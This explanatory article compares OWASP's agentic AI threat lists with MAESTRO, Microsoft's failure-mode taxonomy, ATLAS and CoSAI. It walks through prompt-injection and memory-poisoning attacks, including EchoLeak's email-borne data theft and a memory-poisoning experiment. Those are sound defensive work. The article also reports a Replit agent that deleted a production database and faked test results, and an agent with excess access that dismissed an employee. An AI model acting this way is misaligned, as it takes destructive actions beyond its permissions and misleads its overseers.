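# How OWASP's guidance on AI agent security relates to MAESTRO, CoSAI, Microsoft's failure modes and MITRE ATLAS

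## The OWASP documents and the four frameworks beside them

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Many programmers know it for the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project began with a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Since early 2025, the project's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) has published guidance on AI agents. Four other bodies of work cover many of the same topics: MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance; Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes; ATLAS, from the US research non-profit MITRE; and the agentic work of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. A security team that uses two of these together will find the same attacks under different names, and often in different kinds of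 categories.

### Agents and their weak points

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, often with stored memory. An agent can search for fares, book a flight and put it in the user's calendar, whereas a chatbot can only describe the flight. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, an email account or a program that runs code. The model writes text that names a tool and gives its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface for connecting agents to external tools and data, including tools that strangers maintain.

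Memory may last for one session or many. Some systems divide a job among several agents, typically with one handing out tasks and the others reporting back. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises the messages between them.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this with text from an untrusted source that the model reads as an instruction. An attacker can type the text in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a web page, document or email that the agent will read later. With a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. But an agent may hold its user's permissions, which the attacker can then use through the agent. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. Memory poisoning, which means planting false or hostile content in what an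 agent stores and later relies on, can prolong the effect long after the original message is gone.

Threat modelling is a structured way to find and address risks in a system. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the initiative's detailed catalogue of threats, takes its outline from four questions in a practitioners' manifesto on threat modelling: what the team is building, what might go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

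### From fifteen threats to a Top 10

OWASP generally calls that catalogue by its subtitle, *Threats and Mitigations*. The first version, published in February 2025, listed fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15. In April the initiative added a guide that applies MAESTRO to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) followed in July and gives technical advice for builders. Version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* came out in December 2025, alongside the new Top 10, and expanded the list to seventeen threats.

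The new material is slightly inconsistent with the old text. Version 1.1 still states that OWASP introduced no separate supply-chain threat, because the LLM list covered the subject, but a few pages later the table introduces one as T17.

The reader finds the threats that apply to a system by answering six questions about whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement, or works with other agents.

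| Threat, version 1.1 | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | False or hostile content enters the agent's memory and alters later decisions | Memory |
| T2 Tool misuse | Deceptive input leads the agent to abuse tools it has permission to use | Tools |
| T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions | Tools |
| T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services | Tools |
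| T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | A falsehood spreads and grows through memory, tools or other agents | Memory |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plan or objective | Planning |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions in pursuit of a goal | Planning |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Poor logs leave nobody able to reconstruct what the agent did | Planning |
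| T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as a user or agent, or steals an agent's identity | Authentication |
| T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | A flood of requests wears down the people who review the agent's actions | People |
| T11 Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | An attacker gets the agent to write or run hostile code | Tools |
| T12 Agent communication poisoning | False information enters the messages between agents | Other agents |
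| T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates outside normal monitoring | Other agents |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits delegation and trust between agents | Other agents |
| T15 Human manipulation | A compromised agent misleads a user who trusts it | People |
| T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP or A2A | Tools |
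| T17 Supply chain compromise | A hostile or faulty model, library or tool becomes part of the agent | Tools |

Each threat comes with countermeasures. For T1 they include checking content before it enters memory, keeping sessions apart, and saving snapshots so that operators can roll back.

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is shorter and is built around incidents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts with the work and dates it 9 December 2025. The initiative's co-leads, John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario, announced it with Keren Katz, who co-led the list. The incidents in the table are examples that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario gave in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

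| Entry | What happens | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent puts legitimate tools to harmful use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked or inherited credentials give too much access | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned or fake tools, prompts or agents enter at run time | GitHub MCP exploit |
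| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted content steers later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds sure | None |
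| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

The announcement calls these risks the "lived experience" of early adopters, which fits the six entries with an incident but less clearly fits the other four. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck from January, illustrates those four with scenarios rather than named events. Some of its slides keep names from the release candidate, such as "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06, which can confuse anyone matching entries across documents by title.

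T-numbers don't correspond exactly to Top 10 entries. T1 in version 1.1 and ASI06 are about the closest match, but they differ in scope. T1 covers the agent's memory. For retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, *Threats and Mitigations* mostly refers the reader to the LLM list. ASI06 covers both the agent's memory and the retrieved documents.

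T17 matches the Top 10 less neatly. Its name suggests ASI04, since both concern the supply chain, but the announcement of the Top 10 lists OWASP's two real examples of T17 under other entries. The first, listed under ASI02, is an attack on Amazon's Q coding assistant. An attacker slipped a destructive prompt into the assistant's code repository, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it, though the prompt failed to work as intended. In the second, listed under ASI10, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the loss. The entries differ even though the same group released both documents together and described them as synchronised.

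This matters for anyone who wants to automate the translation. ConstantX's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a testing vendor's account of its method, describes assigning a T-number and then looking up the matching ASI entry in a cross-reference table. That will produce consistent labels, but not necessarily the ones OWASP would choose, because a classifier can reasonably file an incident by its cause, its course or its result.

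### EchoLeak under OWASP's headings

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works across a user's email and office documents. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* identifies it as CVE-2025-32711 and describes it as proof that data theft can be "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

Sotiropoulos explains the attack through a simplified variant. An outsider sends an email with instructions hidden in its text. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, Copilot reads the hostile message along with the others, follows its instructions, and sends private correspondence out of the organisation. Copilot acts with the victim's permissions, so a system that checks only the user's identity will treat the activity as legitimate. Sotiropoulos therefore recommends narrower permissions for the agent,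 checks on the content it reads, monitoring of its use, and separation of duties.

The Top 10 places the case under ASI01. The best match in *Threats and Mitigations* 1.1 is T6. Under T6, the document's sample threat model for an enterprise copilot includes a user who asks for a normal email summary, and instructions already in the inbox that make the copilot steal data instead. T2 fits as a second label, because the copilot misuses access it legitimately has. T1 does not fit, because the attack needs no lasting change to the agent's memory. T3 is doubtful, because nobody had to gain extra permissions.

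### Four other ways to divide the subject

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method in which the analyst divides an agent system into seven layers and looks for threats in each. Microsoft's taxonomy lists failure modes, the ways an agent system can fail in safety or security. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques, the methods an attacker uses to pursue a goal against an AI system. CoSAI sets out design principles and controls for people who build and run agents.

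Layers, techniques, failure modes and controls are different kinds of thing. A layer is a place in the system, and a technique is something an attacker does there. A failure mode describes what the system does wrong as a result, and a control is a measure that might have prevented it. EchoLeak involves all four, but the hidden instruction in an email and the loss of the victim's correspondence are still separate items, however carefully they are worded.

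The relations are also many to many. Eleven of the seventeen threats appear in OWASP's sample model of an enterprise copilot, and the examples for eight of them involve indirect prompt injection. That one technique leads to memory poisoning, tool misuse, impersonation and several other outcomes. A single control can also relate to more than one threat. Human approval, which requires a person to confirm an agent's action before it goes ahead, is one of the countermeasures for T7 and the target of the attack in T10.

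Readers can use a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one framework with those of another, to find where to look next, but a filled cell means only that two entries are related. A company that has dealt with one of the eight threats linked to a technique may still be vulnerable to the other seven.

### What OWASP has mapped so far

The mappings planned for the Top 10 were mostly to other OWASP projects. Sotiropoulos's slide on the goals for the list names five, all from OWASP: the LLM Top 10, *Threats and Mitigations*, AIVSS (which scores the severity of AI vulnerabilities), CycloneDX (a format for inventories of software components) and a list of risks for non-human identities such as service accounts. The slide does not include MAESTRO, Microsoft's taxonomy, ATLAS or CoSAI's work. Because it describes goals, it is weaker evidence than the Top 10's own appendix would be, but vendors'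 descriptions of the finished list support part of it. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports cross-references to the LLM list and OWASP's agentic threat taxonomy, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports cross-references to the LLM list and AIVSS.

OWASP's AIVSS indirectly links the agentic Top 10 to MAESTRO. In version 0.8, one appendix maps AIVSS's core risks to the Top 10, and another maps them to MAESTRO's layers. A reader can therefore trace a Top 10 entry to a layer in two steps, with some loss of precision at each.

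The slide also listed a planned mapping to AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents, which OWASP published on 25 May 2026. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps in both directions between requirements and risks. It also identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity, containment at run time and proof of where components came from. Finding such gaps is probably the most useful thing a mapping can do, since readers learn more from a gap than from another loose match.

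OWASP's mappings included ATLAS by September 2026. OWASP (2026) announced that the new edition of the LLM Top 10 had expanded its mappings to ATLAS and the agentic list, among others. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 risks from four OWASP lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS.

OWASP has also updated its supporting documents. *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* is now at version 2.01. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that this version replaces the plausible threats of the 2025 edition with catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports. According to Zenity's *AMA Webinar*, it also revises the taxonomy of agents and includes a live incident tracker. The builders' guide is now *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. OWASP also tags the incidents in its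 quarterly roundups with entries from both Top 10 lists.

*Threats and Mitigations* 1.1 links tool misuse to LLM06:2025, Excessive Agency, the LLM list's entry for systems with too much freedom to act. Excessive Agency is number three in the list's 2026 edition, so "LLM06" without a year no longer identifies it.

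## How OWASP adopted the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO method

OWASP based one of its guides on MAESTRO but chose not to follow it in another. The method comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes guidance on cloud and AI security. Ken Huang, who co-chairs the CSA's AI safety working groups, published it on 6 February 2025, the same month OWASP released its first list of fifteen threats. MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome.

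### The gaps Huang saw in older methods

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) starts from six existing methods. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst asks which of these could happen at each part of a system. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but finds it neglects attacks on machine-learning models, agents' unpredictable decisions and the effects of agents on one another. PASTA, a seven-stage method that takes the attacker's point of view, has similar gaps and needs more resources. LINDDUN deals mainly with privacy.

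Huang gives two examples. An attacker could corrupt a trading agent so that it maximises losses, or several agents in one market could collude to manipulate prices. A traditional analysis may overlook both, because each agent's software could be working as designed.

Some of the gaps are narrower than Huang suggests. STRIDE already covers tampering by name, and poisoning a model's training data is a form of tampering. But analysts who don't already know about that attack won't think to check the training data just because they see the word "tampering". MAESTRO is useful mostly because it helps analysts know where to look.

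### Seven layers, then the connections between them

Huang lists threats for each of MAESTRO's seven layers.

| MAESTRO layer | What it contains | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Foundation models | The language model or other core AI model | Inputs crafted to fool the model; hidden triggers |
| 2 Data operations | Databases, document retrieval and other stored data | Poisoned data; theft of data |
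| 3 Agent frameworks | The software used to build agents | Compromised libraries; weak input checks |
| 4 Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | Tampered container images; hijacked computing power |
| 5 Evaluation and observability | Testing, logs and monitoring | Rigged benchmarks; false monitoring data |
| 6 Security and compliance | Controls that apply across all the other layers | Poisoned or evaded AI security agents |
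| 7 Agent ecosystem | The applications, users and other agents around an agent | Tool misuse; goal manipulation; impersonation |

The lists contain fifty threats, thirteen of them in layer 7. Layer 6 is unusual because its seven threats all concern AI agents that do security work, and none is about ordinary access control. By the end of April, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) was using layer 6 for authentication, access controls and privacy policies, which most readers would probably expect to find there.

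The procedure has six steps. The analyst first breaks the system down into the seven layers and records each agent's capabilities and goals. The second step is to look for threats within each layer, adapting Huang's lists to the system. The third is to look for threats that cross layers. Huang describes an attacker who breaks into a container in layer 4, uses that access to plant false data in layer 2, and so corrupts the model in layer 1 at its next update. The last three steps are to rate each threat by likelihood and impact, plan countermeasures for the most serious ones, and put those countermeasures in place while monitoring the system and revising the threat model.

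For example, Huang and Habler's analysis of A2A, the protocol for messages between agents, rates impersonation of an agent as a high risk, with medium likelihood and high impact. They rate theft of the model through repeated queries as a medium risk because they think it is unlikely. These ratings are judgements in words on a loose scale, and they call one threat's risk "elevated" without defining that level. They also list countermeasures for each threat, such as signed messages against tampering and a registry of trusted agents against impersonation.

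Their analysis is also repetitive. Hostile content in a message appears in layer 1 as an attack on the model, in layer 2 as poisoned data and in layer 3 as message injection. All three entries recommend checking the input. A team that counts threats by layer could count one weakness three times.

A written threat model is least useful for the monitoring step, because it goes out of date as the code changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a tool that automatically assigns threats to MAESTRO's categories so that developers can repeat the analysis whenever they change the software.

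### OWASP's two positions

In version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations*, OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE. OWASP says it didn't follow MAESTRO in the document because formal methodologies can put off newcomers who are still learning what the threats are, and because MAESTRO also covers traditional machine-learning and application threats, while OWASP wanted to concentrate on those specific to agents. OWASP instead organises the threats around a reference architecture and advises readers to choose a method that suits their organisation, bearing in mind what MAESTRO adds for agents.

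The point about scope is fair, because Huang's layer 4 includes threats to any cloud software, such as tampered container images and servers hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. OWASP gives no evidence that methodologies deter newcomers, but fifty threats in seven layers are more to take in than six questions about an agent.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, published on 23 April 2025, uses MAESTRO to apply OWASP's list of threats to multi-agent systems. According to hackernoobtips' *Navigating the Labyrinth*, a summary of the guide, the guide covers MAESTRO's seven layers, the connections between them, and how four features of agents make threats worse: unpredictable output, autonomy, identity management, and communication between agents. It also places the screens people use to review an agent's work in layer 5, so an attack that overwhelms human reviewers (T10) would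 belong there.

OWASP still had reservations about MAESTRO in version 1.1, which came out eight months after the guide. The two positions are compatible because the documents have different purposes. *Threats and Mitigations* is a catalogue of threats, and the guide shows how to look for those threats in a particular system. The overview (chapter *00*) of a community playbook based on the guide also describes MAESTRO as a complement to the threat list, not a replacement for it.

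Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that the chipmaker NVIDIA refers heavily to the guide in a framework for agent safety and security.

### An expense agent, layer by layer

One of the guide's three case studies is an agent that handles employees' expense claims, which the community playbook retells in chapter 10. The agent reads a claim, retrieves the relevant company policy and uses tools to process the payment. A person reviews some of its work. The retrieval system stores policies as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and finds passages close in meaning to the claim.

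The main threat in layer 1 is inconsistency. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the agent may approve a receipt one time and flag it the next. An employee who noticed this could keep resubmitting a doubtful claim until the agent approved it.

In layer 2, the company may change its expense policy without updating the stored embeddings. The agent then applies the old rules, even though nobody has attacked it and the model is working normally. An employee could also exploit the retrieval system by describing an expense so that it resembles a permitted category and the system retrieves a lenient passage.

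The cross-layer threat combines a fault in the model with the way retrieval works:

1. The model invents a rule, for instance that the company pays for a certain kind of trip (layer 1).
2. The retrieval system searches for text similar to that rule and returns a passage that seems to support it (layer 2).
3. The agent treats the passage as confirmation and approves the claim (layer 3).

An analyst who examined only the retrieval system might find nothing wrong, since it returned the passage closest to the query. The playbook rates this chain as the most dangerous finding in the case. It recommends requiring human approval where money is at stake and enforcing limits in software outside the model, because a model that can be wrong about the rules can't be relied on to apply them.

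*Threats and Mitigations* 1.1 has its own model of an expense agent, with nine threats. Every example in it involves an attacker or a compromised agent. The layered analysis also includes faults that can occur without either, such as the out-of-date policy. But the playbook's key findings don't include one attack in OWASP's model, in which an attacker floods reviewers with thousands of minor requests until they approve a fraudulent one. Using both would give a better picture of the system than using either alone.

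### Where EchoLeak belongs

EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out private correspondence, involves at least three MAESTRO layers. The hostile email arrives with the data that Copilot retrieves, in layer 2. In layer 1, the model treats part of that data as an instruction. The results are goal manipulation and tool misuse, which Huang lists in layer 7. Huang's threat lists for the layers have no entry called prompt injection, but the term appears later in the article, in a discussion of chat agents that accept a wide range of inputs.

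EchoLeak is therefore best described as a cross-layer threat that runs from layer 2 through layer 1 to layer 7. Huang's data leakage category, in which information from one layer escapes through another, fits it reasonably well. Hingel's *AI/Agentic Threat Modeling* (2026) cites EchoLeak as an example of a multi-step attack that methods based on separate components miss. MAESTRO would have the same weakness if a team stopped after the second step of the procedure.

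A team that has to assign a threat to one layer needs a rule for choosing it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, assigns a threat to layer 1 only if it depends on the model's behaviour. It puts one threat in layer 1 because that threat exploits the model's response to poisoned context. EchoLeak would also go in layer 1 under this rule.

Other analysts could defend a different choice. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of agents that use MCP by writing code, places hijacking through hostile input in layer 1 and data theft in layer 7, whereas Huang puts data theft in layer 2. So two teams could file the same incident under different layers without either misreading the method, and anyone comparing their results would need to know which rule each had used.

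### The people on both sides

OWASP's use of MAESTRO is not an independent endorsement. Version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* credits Huang and Idan Habler, of the software company Intuit, as core contributors, and gives CSA as one of Huang's two affiliations. Habler and Huang's analysis of A2A appeared on CSA's site on 30 April 2025, a week after OWASP released its guide.

Huang also co-chairs OWASP's AIVSS project and co-wrote its Top 10 for LLM applications, according to Snyk's biography, *Ken Huang*. The AIVSS document links to Huang's MAESTRO article.

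This overlap probably explains why OWASP adopted the method so quickly, but the credits don't show who wrote the passage on MAESTRO or who argued for or against using it. Many other people worked on *Threats and Mitigations*, including its two co-leads, and they still chose not to organise it by MAESTRO's layers.

The close connection has led some writers to wrongly credit OWASP with creating MAESTRO. The hackernoobtips summary describes it as a product of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, and *OWASP MAESTRO Agentic AI Security*, a blog post, says that OWASP developed it. Huang published MAESTRO with CSA eleven weeks before the OWASP guide came out.

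Published uses of MAESTRO can also be less independent than they look. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies the method to the same protocol as Huang and Habler, and several sentences in its introduction to MAESTRO are identical or nearly identical to theirs. *Beyond the Mandate* is better evidence that other researchers find the method useful, because it has its own rules for assigning layers.

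### Two meanings for T16 and T17

The first fifteen T-numbers mean much the same thing everywhere. After T15, the documents conflict.

| Number | *Threats and Mitigations* 1.1 | Community playbook | Blog post on the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| T16 | Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | Model inconsistency | Not listed |
| T17 | Supply chain compromise | Semantic drift (out-of-date policy data) | Semantic drift |
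| T22 | None | Exposed service account | Selective changes to logs |
| T23 | None | Selective changes to logs | Not listed |
| T26 | None | Reserved | Model instability |

The playbook numbers its threats up to T47. Chapter *02*, the threat taxonomy, calls T16 to T47 "project-local identifiers" and warns that they are not part of OWASP's official taxonomy. But the same chapter also describes them as "formally cataloged", and the case studies chapter presents them as findings from OWASP's guide.

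The numbers probably originated in the guide. The blog post credits its list to OWASP and cites the guide but not the playbook. Its numbers match the playbook's for some threats, including T17, T18 and T19, which suggests a common origin. They differ for others, so neither list appears to be a direct copy of the other. This evidence is indirect, and because the lists differ, neither is reliable for looking up what the guide calls a particular threat.

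The status of T16 and T17 is clearer. On its page for the guide, OWASP calls *Threats and Mitigations* its "master" taxonomy of threats to agents, so since December 2025 T16 has officially meant protocol abuse and T17 supply chain compromise, regardless of how an earlier document used them. Version 1.1 assigns no numbers above T17.

The categories differ as well as the numbers, so renumbering the older entries would not solve the problem. The playbook has separate entries for a rogue MCP server (T47), an attacker who impersonates an MCP client (T40) and mismatched data formats (T41). The official T16 covers attacks on flaws in MCP and similar protocols in a single entry. "T17" alone in a security report could refer to a malicious library or an out-of-date expense policy, which need different fixes, so the reader has to know which document and version the number comes from.

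Similar labels add to the confusion. In Huang and Habler's T1.1, the first digit is the MAESTRO layer, so the label is unrelated to OWASP's T1, which is memory poisoning.

### Are seventeen more threats missing?

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, argue that OWASP's guide leaves out many ways that groups of agents fail. They propose seventeen more classes of threat, and rate ten as not covered by OWASP and seven as partly covered. They use research on multi-agent systems to anticipate failures before they appear in real incidents.

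Several of the proposals are useful additions, including two that none of OWASP's seventeen threats clearly describes. In the first, an attacker divides a harmful task among agents with different safety rules, so that each does something acceptable and no single agent's logs reveal the whole task. In the second, a security filter rewrites a message to remove anything suspicious but loses part of its meaning, which causes the next agent to return the wrong data.

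Their assessment of hallucinations is much weaker. They write that OWASP treats these as "isolated events" rather than something that spreads between agents, and they credit only tool misuse and memory poisoning with partial coverage. But OWASP lists this spread as a threat, T5, cascading hallucination attacks. In an example from version 1.1, an agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then accept the error and act on it.

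That version appeared after Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's paper, but T5 was already in the original list of fifteen, which the playbook summarizes, defining T5 as false output that spreads through the system. The guide apparently covers the subject too, since the hackernoobtips summary includes a cross-layer case in which a hallucination corrupts data and leads to wrong actions. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt add a specific mechanism, in which one agent invents a software function and a second agent, assigned to check the work, accepts it because the first has been reliable before. This would make a good scenario under T5, but it hardly needs a new class.

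Some of the ten "not covered" labels also look too strict. The paper lists flawed benchmarks as a gap, yet Huang's layer 5 includes adversaries who manipulate evaluations with poisoned datasets or biased tests. Huang leaves out only the case where, without an adversary, agents learn to score well on a poor measure while failing at the task. The paper's example of a checking agent that inherits permission to carry out actions is also close to T3, privilege compromise, which in version 1.1 includes inherited roles and badly configured permissions.

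The count of seventeen therefore overstates how much OWASP has missed. The paper's suggestions for testing may be more useful to a team that already has a threat list. One of them, NetSafe, plants misinformation or harmful prompts in some agents and measures how far the content spreads through networks connected in different ways. A team could use it to find out how serious T5 is in its own system, which T-numbers and MAESTRO layers don't measure.

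## Microsoft's failure modes compared with OWASP's threats

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published version 1.0 of its taxonomy of agent failures on 24 April 2025, two months after OWASP's first list of threats. That version was largely a forecast. Version 2.0, published on 4 June 2026, also draws on a year of attacks against working agents, so it offers some check on the earlier predictions.

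### Twenty-seven failure modes

Microsoft's Red Team started its list with failures it had found in the company's own agents. Other Microsoft teams then reviewed the list, and the Red Team interviewed outside developers. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for identifying how a system can fail and what would follow. The taxonomy covers planned systems as well as existing ones, but leaves out ordinary language model faults unless an agent adds to the problem.

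Microsoft's taxonomy classifies each failure as either security or safety, and as either novel or existing. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. Novel failures are unique to agents, while existing failures already occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
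|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 failure modes, such as loss of organisational knowledge | 6 failure modes, such as agent impersonation |
| Existing | 7 failure modes, such as bias amplification | 10 failure modes, such as memory poisoning |

The security column includes excessive agency, which can occur without an attack. In the example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has full access to the personnel system and dismisses the employee, changing records it should have left alone.

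Failures that Microsoft classes as "existing" can also be high priorities. Bryan and colleagues single out one of them, indirect prompt injection, as potentially the most significant for agents, because agents constantly read outside material and an injection can lead to other failures. Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. A news article, *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), led instead with the ten or more new classes of failure.

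Many of the failure modes in Microsoft's security column have counterparts in OWASP's threat list. For example, resource exhaustion corresponds to T4 and incorrect permissions to T3. Microsoft divides attacks on groups of agents more finely, with separate entries for adding a hostile agent, impersonating an existing one and tampering with the process that creates new ones. OWASP's nearest entries are T9 and T13. OWASP has a threat for hostile code, T11. Microsoft's nearest entry is insufficient isolation, the lack of a barrier to keep such code from reaching other systems.

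### An email assistant with a poisoned memory

The white paper includes one experiment, on memory poisoning. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The assistant could reply to a message, ignore it or notify its user, and it decided what to save in its memory. The team first sent it a malicious email intended to make it save an instruction to forward internal correspondence to an outsider. They then sent thirty test emails. Ten called for a reply, and all ten were about the company's code.

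The attack succeeded in four cases out of ten. In the other six, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory first, and the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. A developer might make the same change to get better replies. The poisoned assistant still handled unrelated email correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

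With only ten emails, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 17% and 69%, and Bryan and colleagues don't state how many runs produced the second figure. They tested one model with one memory design. They recommend defences, such as requiring outside validation before anything enters memory, but don't measure how well these work. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because a planted instruction can't do anything until the assistant reads it.

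Microsoft treats poisoned memory and poisoned knowledge bases as two failure modes, while OWASP's ASI06 combines them. The test assistant in the experiment stored its memories in a document-retrieval system, so the two are hard to separate in this case and OWASP's broader entry is easier to apply.

### What a year of attacks changed

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the revision partly to how quickly agents spread. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, came out in January 2026, and an audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. MCP had also spread widely, and CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen as a person would, had moved from research into products, and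 version 1.0 of the taxonomy had no category for them.

The other reason was the Red Team's own work over twelve months. The team exploited bypass of human approval most consistently. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and the team often combined them. Version 1.0 classed all three as "existing" failures, so a company that tested only for the novel ones would have missed some of the most productive attacks.

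Microsoft's announcement describes frequency only in words such as "high" and "very high". It gives no number of engagements and no count for any failure mode, so readers can't tell how large the differences were or whether a few systems account for most of them. Microsoft also reports that the work falsified some of its earlier predictions, but the announcement doesn't identify them. If it did, teams could stop spending time on them.

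### Seven additions and their OWASP counterparts

Version 2.0 adds seven categories. Microsoft's announcement doesn't match them to OWASP's entries, so the matches below are unofficial and based on comparing definitions. The T-numbers come from *Threats and Mitigations* 1.1.

| Microsoft's addition | What happens | Closest OWASP entries | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component carries instructions that alter the agent's behaviour | ASI04, T17 | Close |
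| Goal hijacking | Instructions that appear to belong to the task redirect the agent's goal | ASI01, T6 | Close |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent makes false claims about its identity or permissions | ASI03, ASI07, T3, T9 | Divided among several |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Images or screen content carry instructions that a person wouldn't notice | ASI01 and T6, for the result only | No dedicated entry |
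| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps | ASI06, T1 | Partial |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits tool descriptions, servers or trust between them | T16, ASI04 | Fairly close |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or internal rules | None | No dedicated entry |

The supply-chain entries are similar in content, but OWASP's older text left the problem to the LLM list. Microsoft calls it novel because a hostile component can redirect an agent through plain language without changing any code. A scanner that checks only for malicious code would miss an attack written into a tool's description. Microsoft therefore advises companies to scan these descriptions for hidden instructions and monitor them for changes.

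A malicious MCP server with a poisoned tool description fits two of Microsoft's categories, supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. OWASP's ASI04 and T16 overlap in much the same way, and a team would need to decide whether it cares more about the component's origin or the protocol it used.

Session context contamination can fall under T1, because OWASP's definition of an agent's memory includes short-term memory within a session. The match is only partial because one of OWASP's countermeasures for T1 is to keep sessions apart, which doesn't help when the hostile material and the harm are in the same session. Microsoft suggests tracking where each piece of context came from and limiting how much outside content can influence the agent's reasoning. Its Red Team found this kind of attack hard to detect because no single step looks clearly wrong.

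OWASP's scope includes visual attacks, since its reference architecture allows images and video as inputs. OWASP classifies these attacks by their effect on the agent's goal, regardless of how the instruction arrives. That is reasonable for a list of risks, but it leaves a gap for testers, because a team could try hundreds of hostile text messages and record ASI01 as covered without testing a single image.

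Disclosure of capabilities, such as an agent revealing the names of its tools, is harder to place in OWASP's lists because it may do little damage by itself. But Microsoft found that many of its most serious attacks depended on such details, which its team could often get just by asking. OWASP's lists would have a code for the later damage but not for the disclosure that made it possible.

### Citations in one direction, reviewers in the other

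Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that Microsoft's failure modes reference *Threats and Mitigations*. That is correct for version 1.0. Bryan and colleagues list the document among thirteen works that influenced theirs, and they cite OWASP's LLM list in a footnote on overreliance. They knew OWASP's work, but they don't match any failure mode to a T-number, so the citations aren't evidence that they adopted OWASP's categories. The same list of influences includes a software project by Ken Huang, the creator of MAESTRO.

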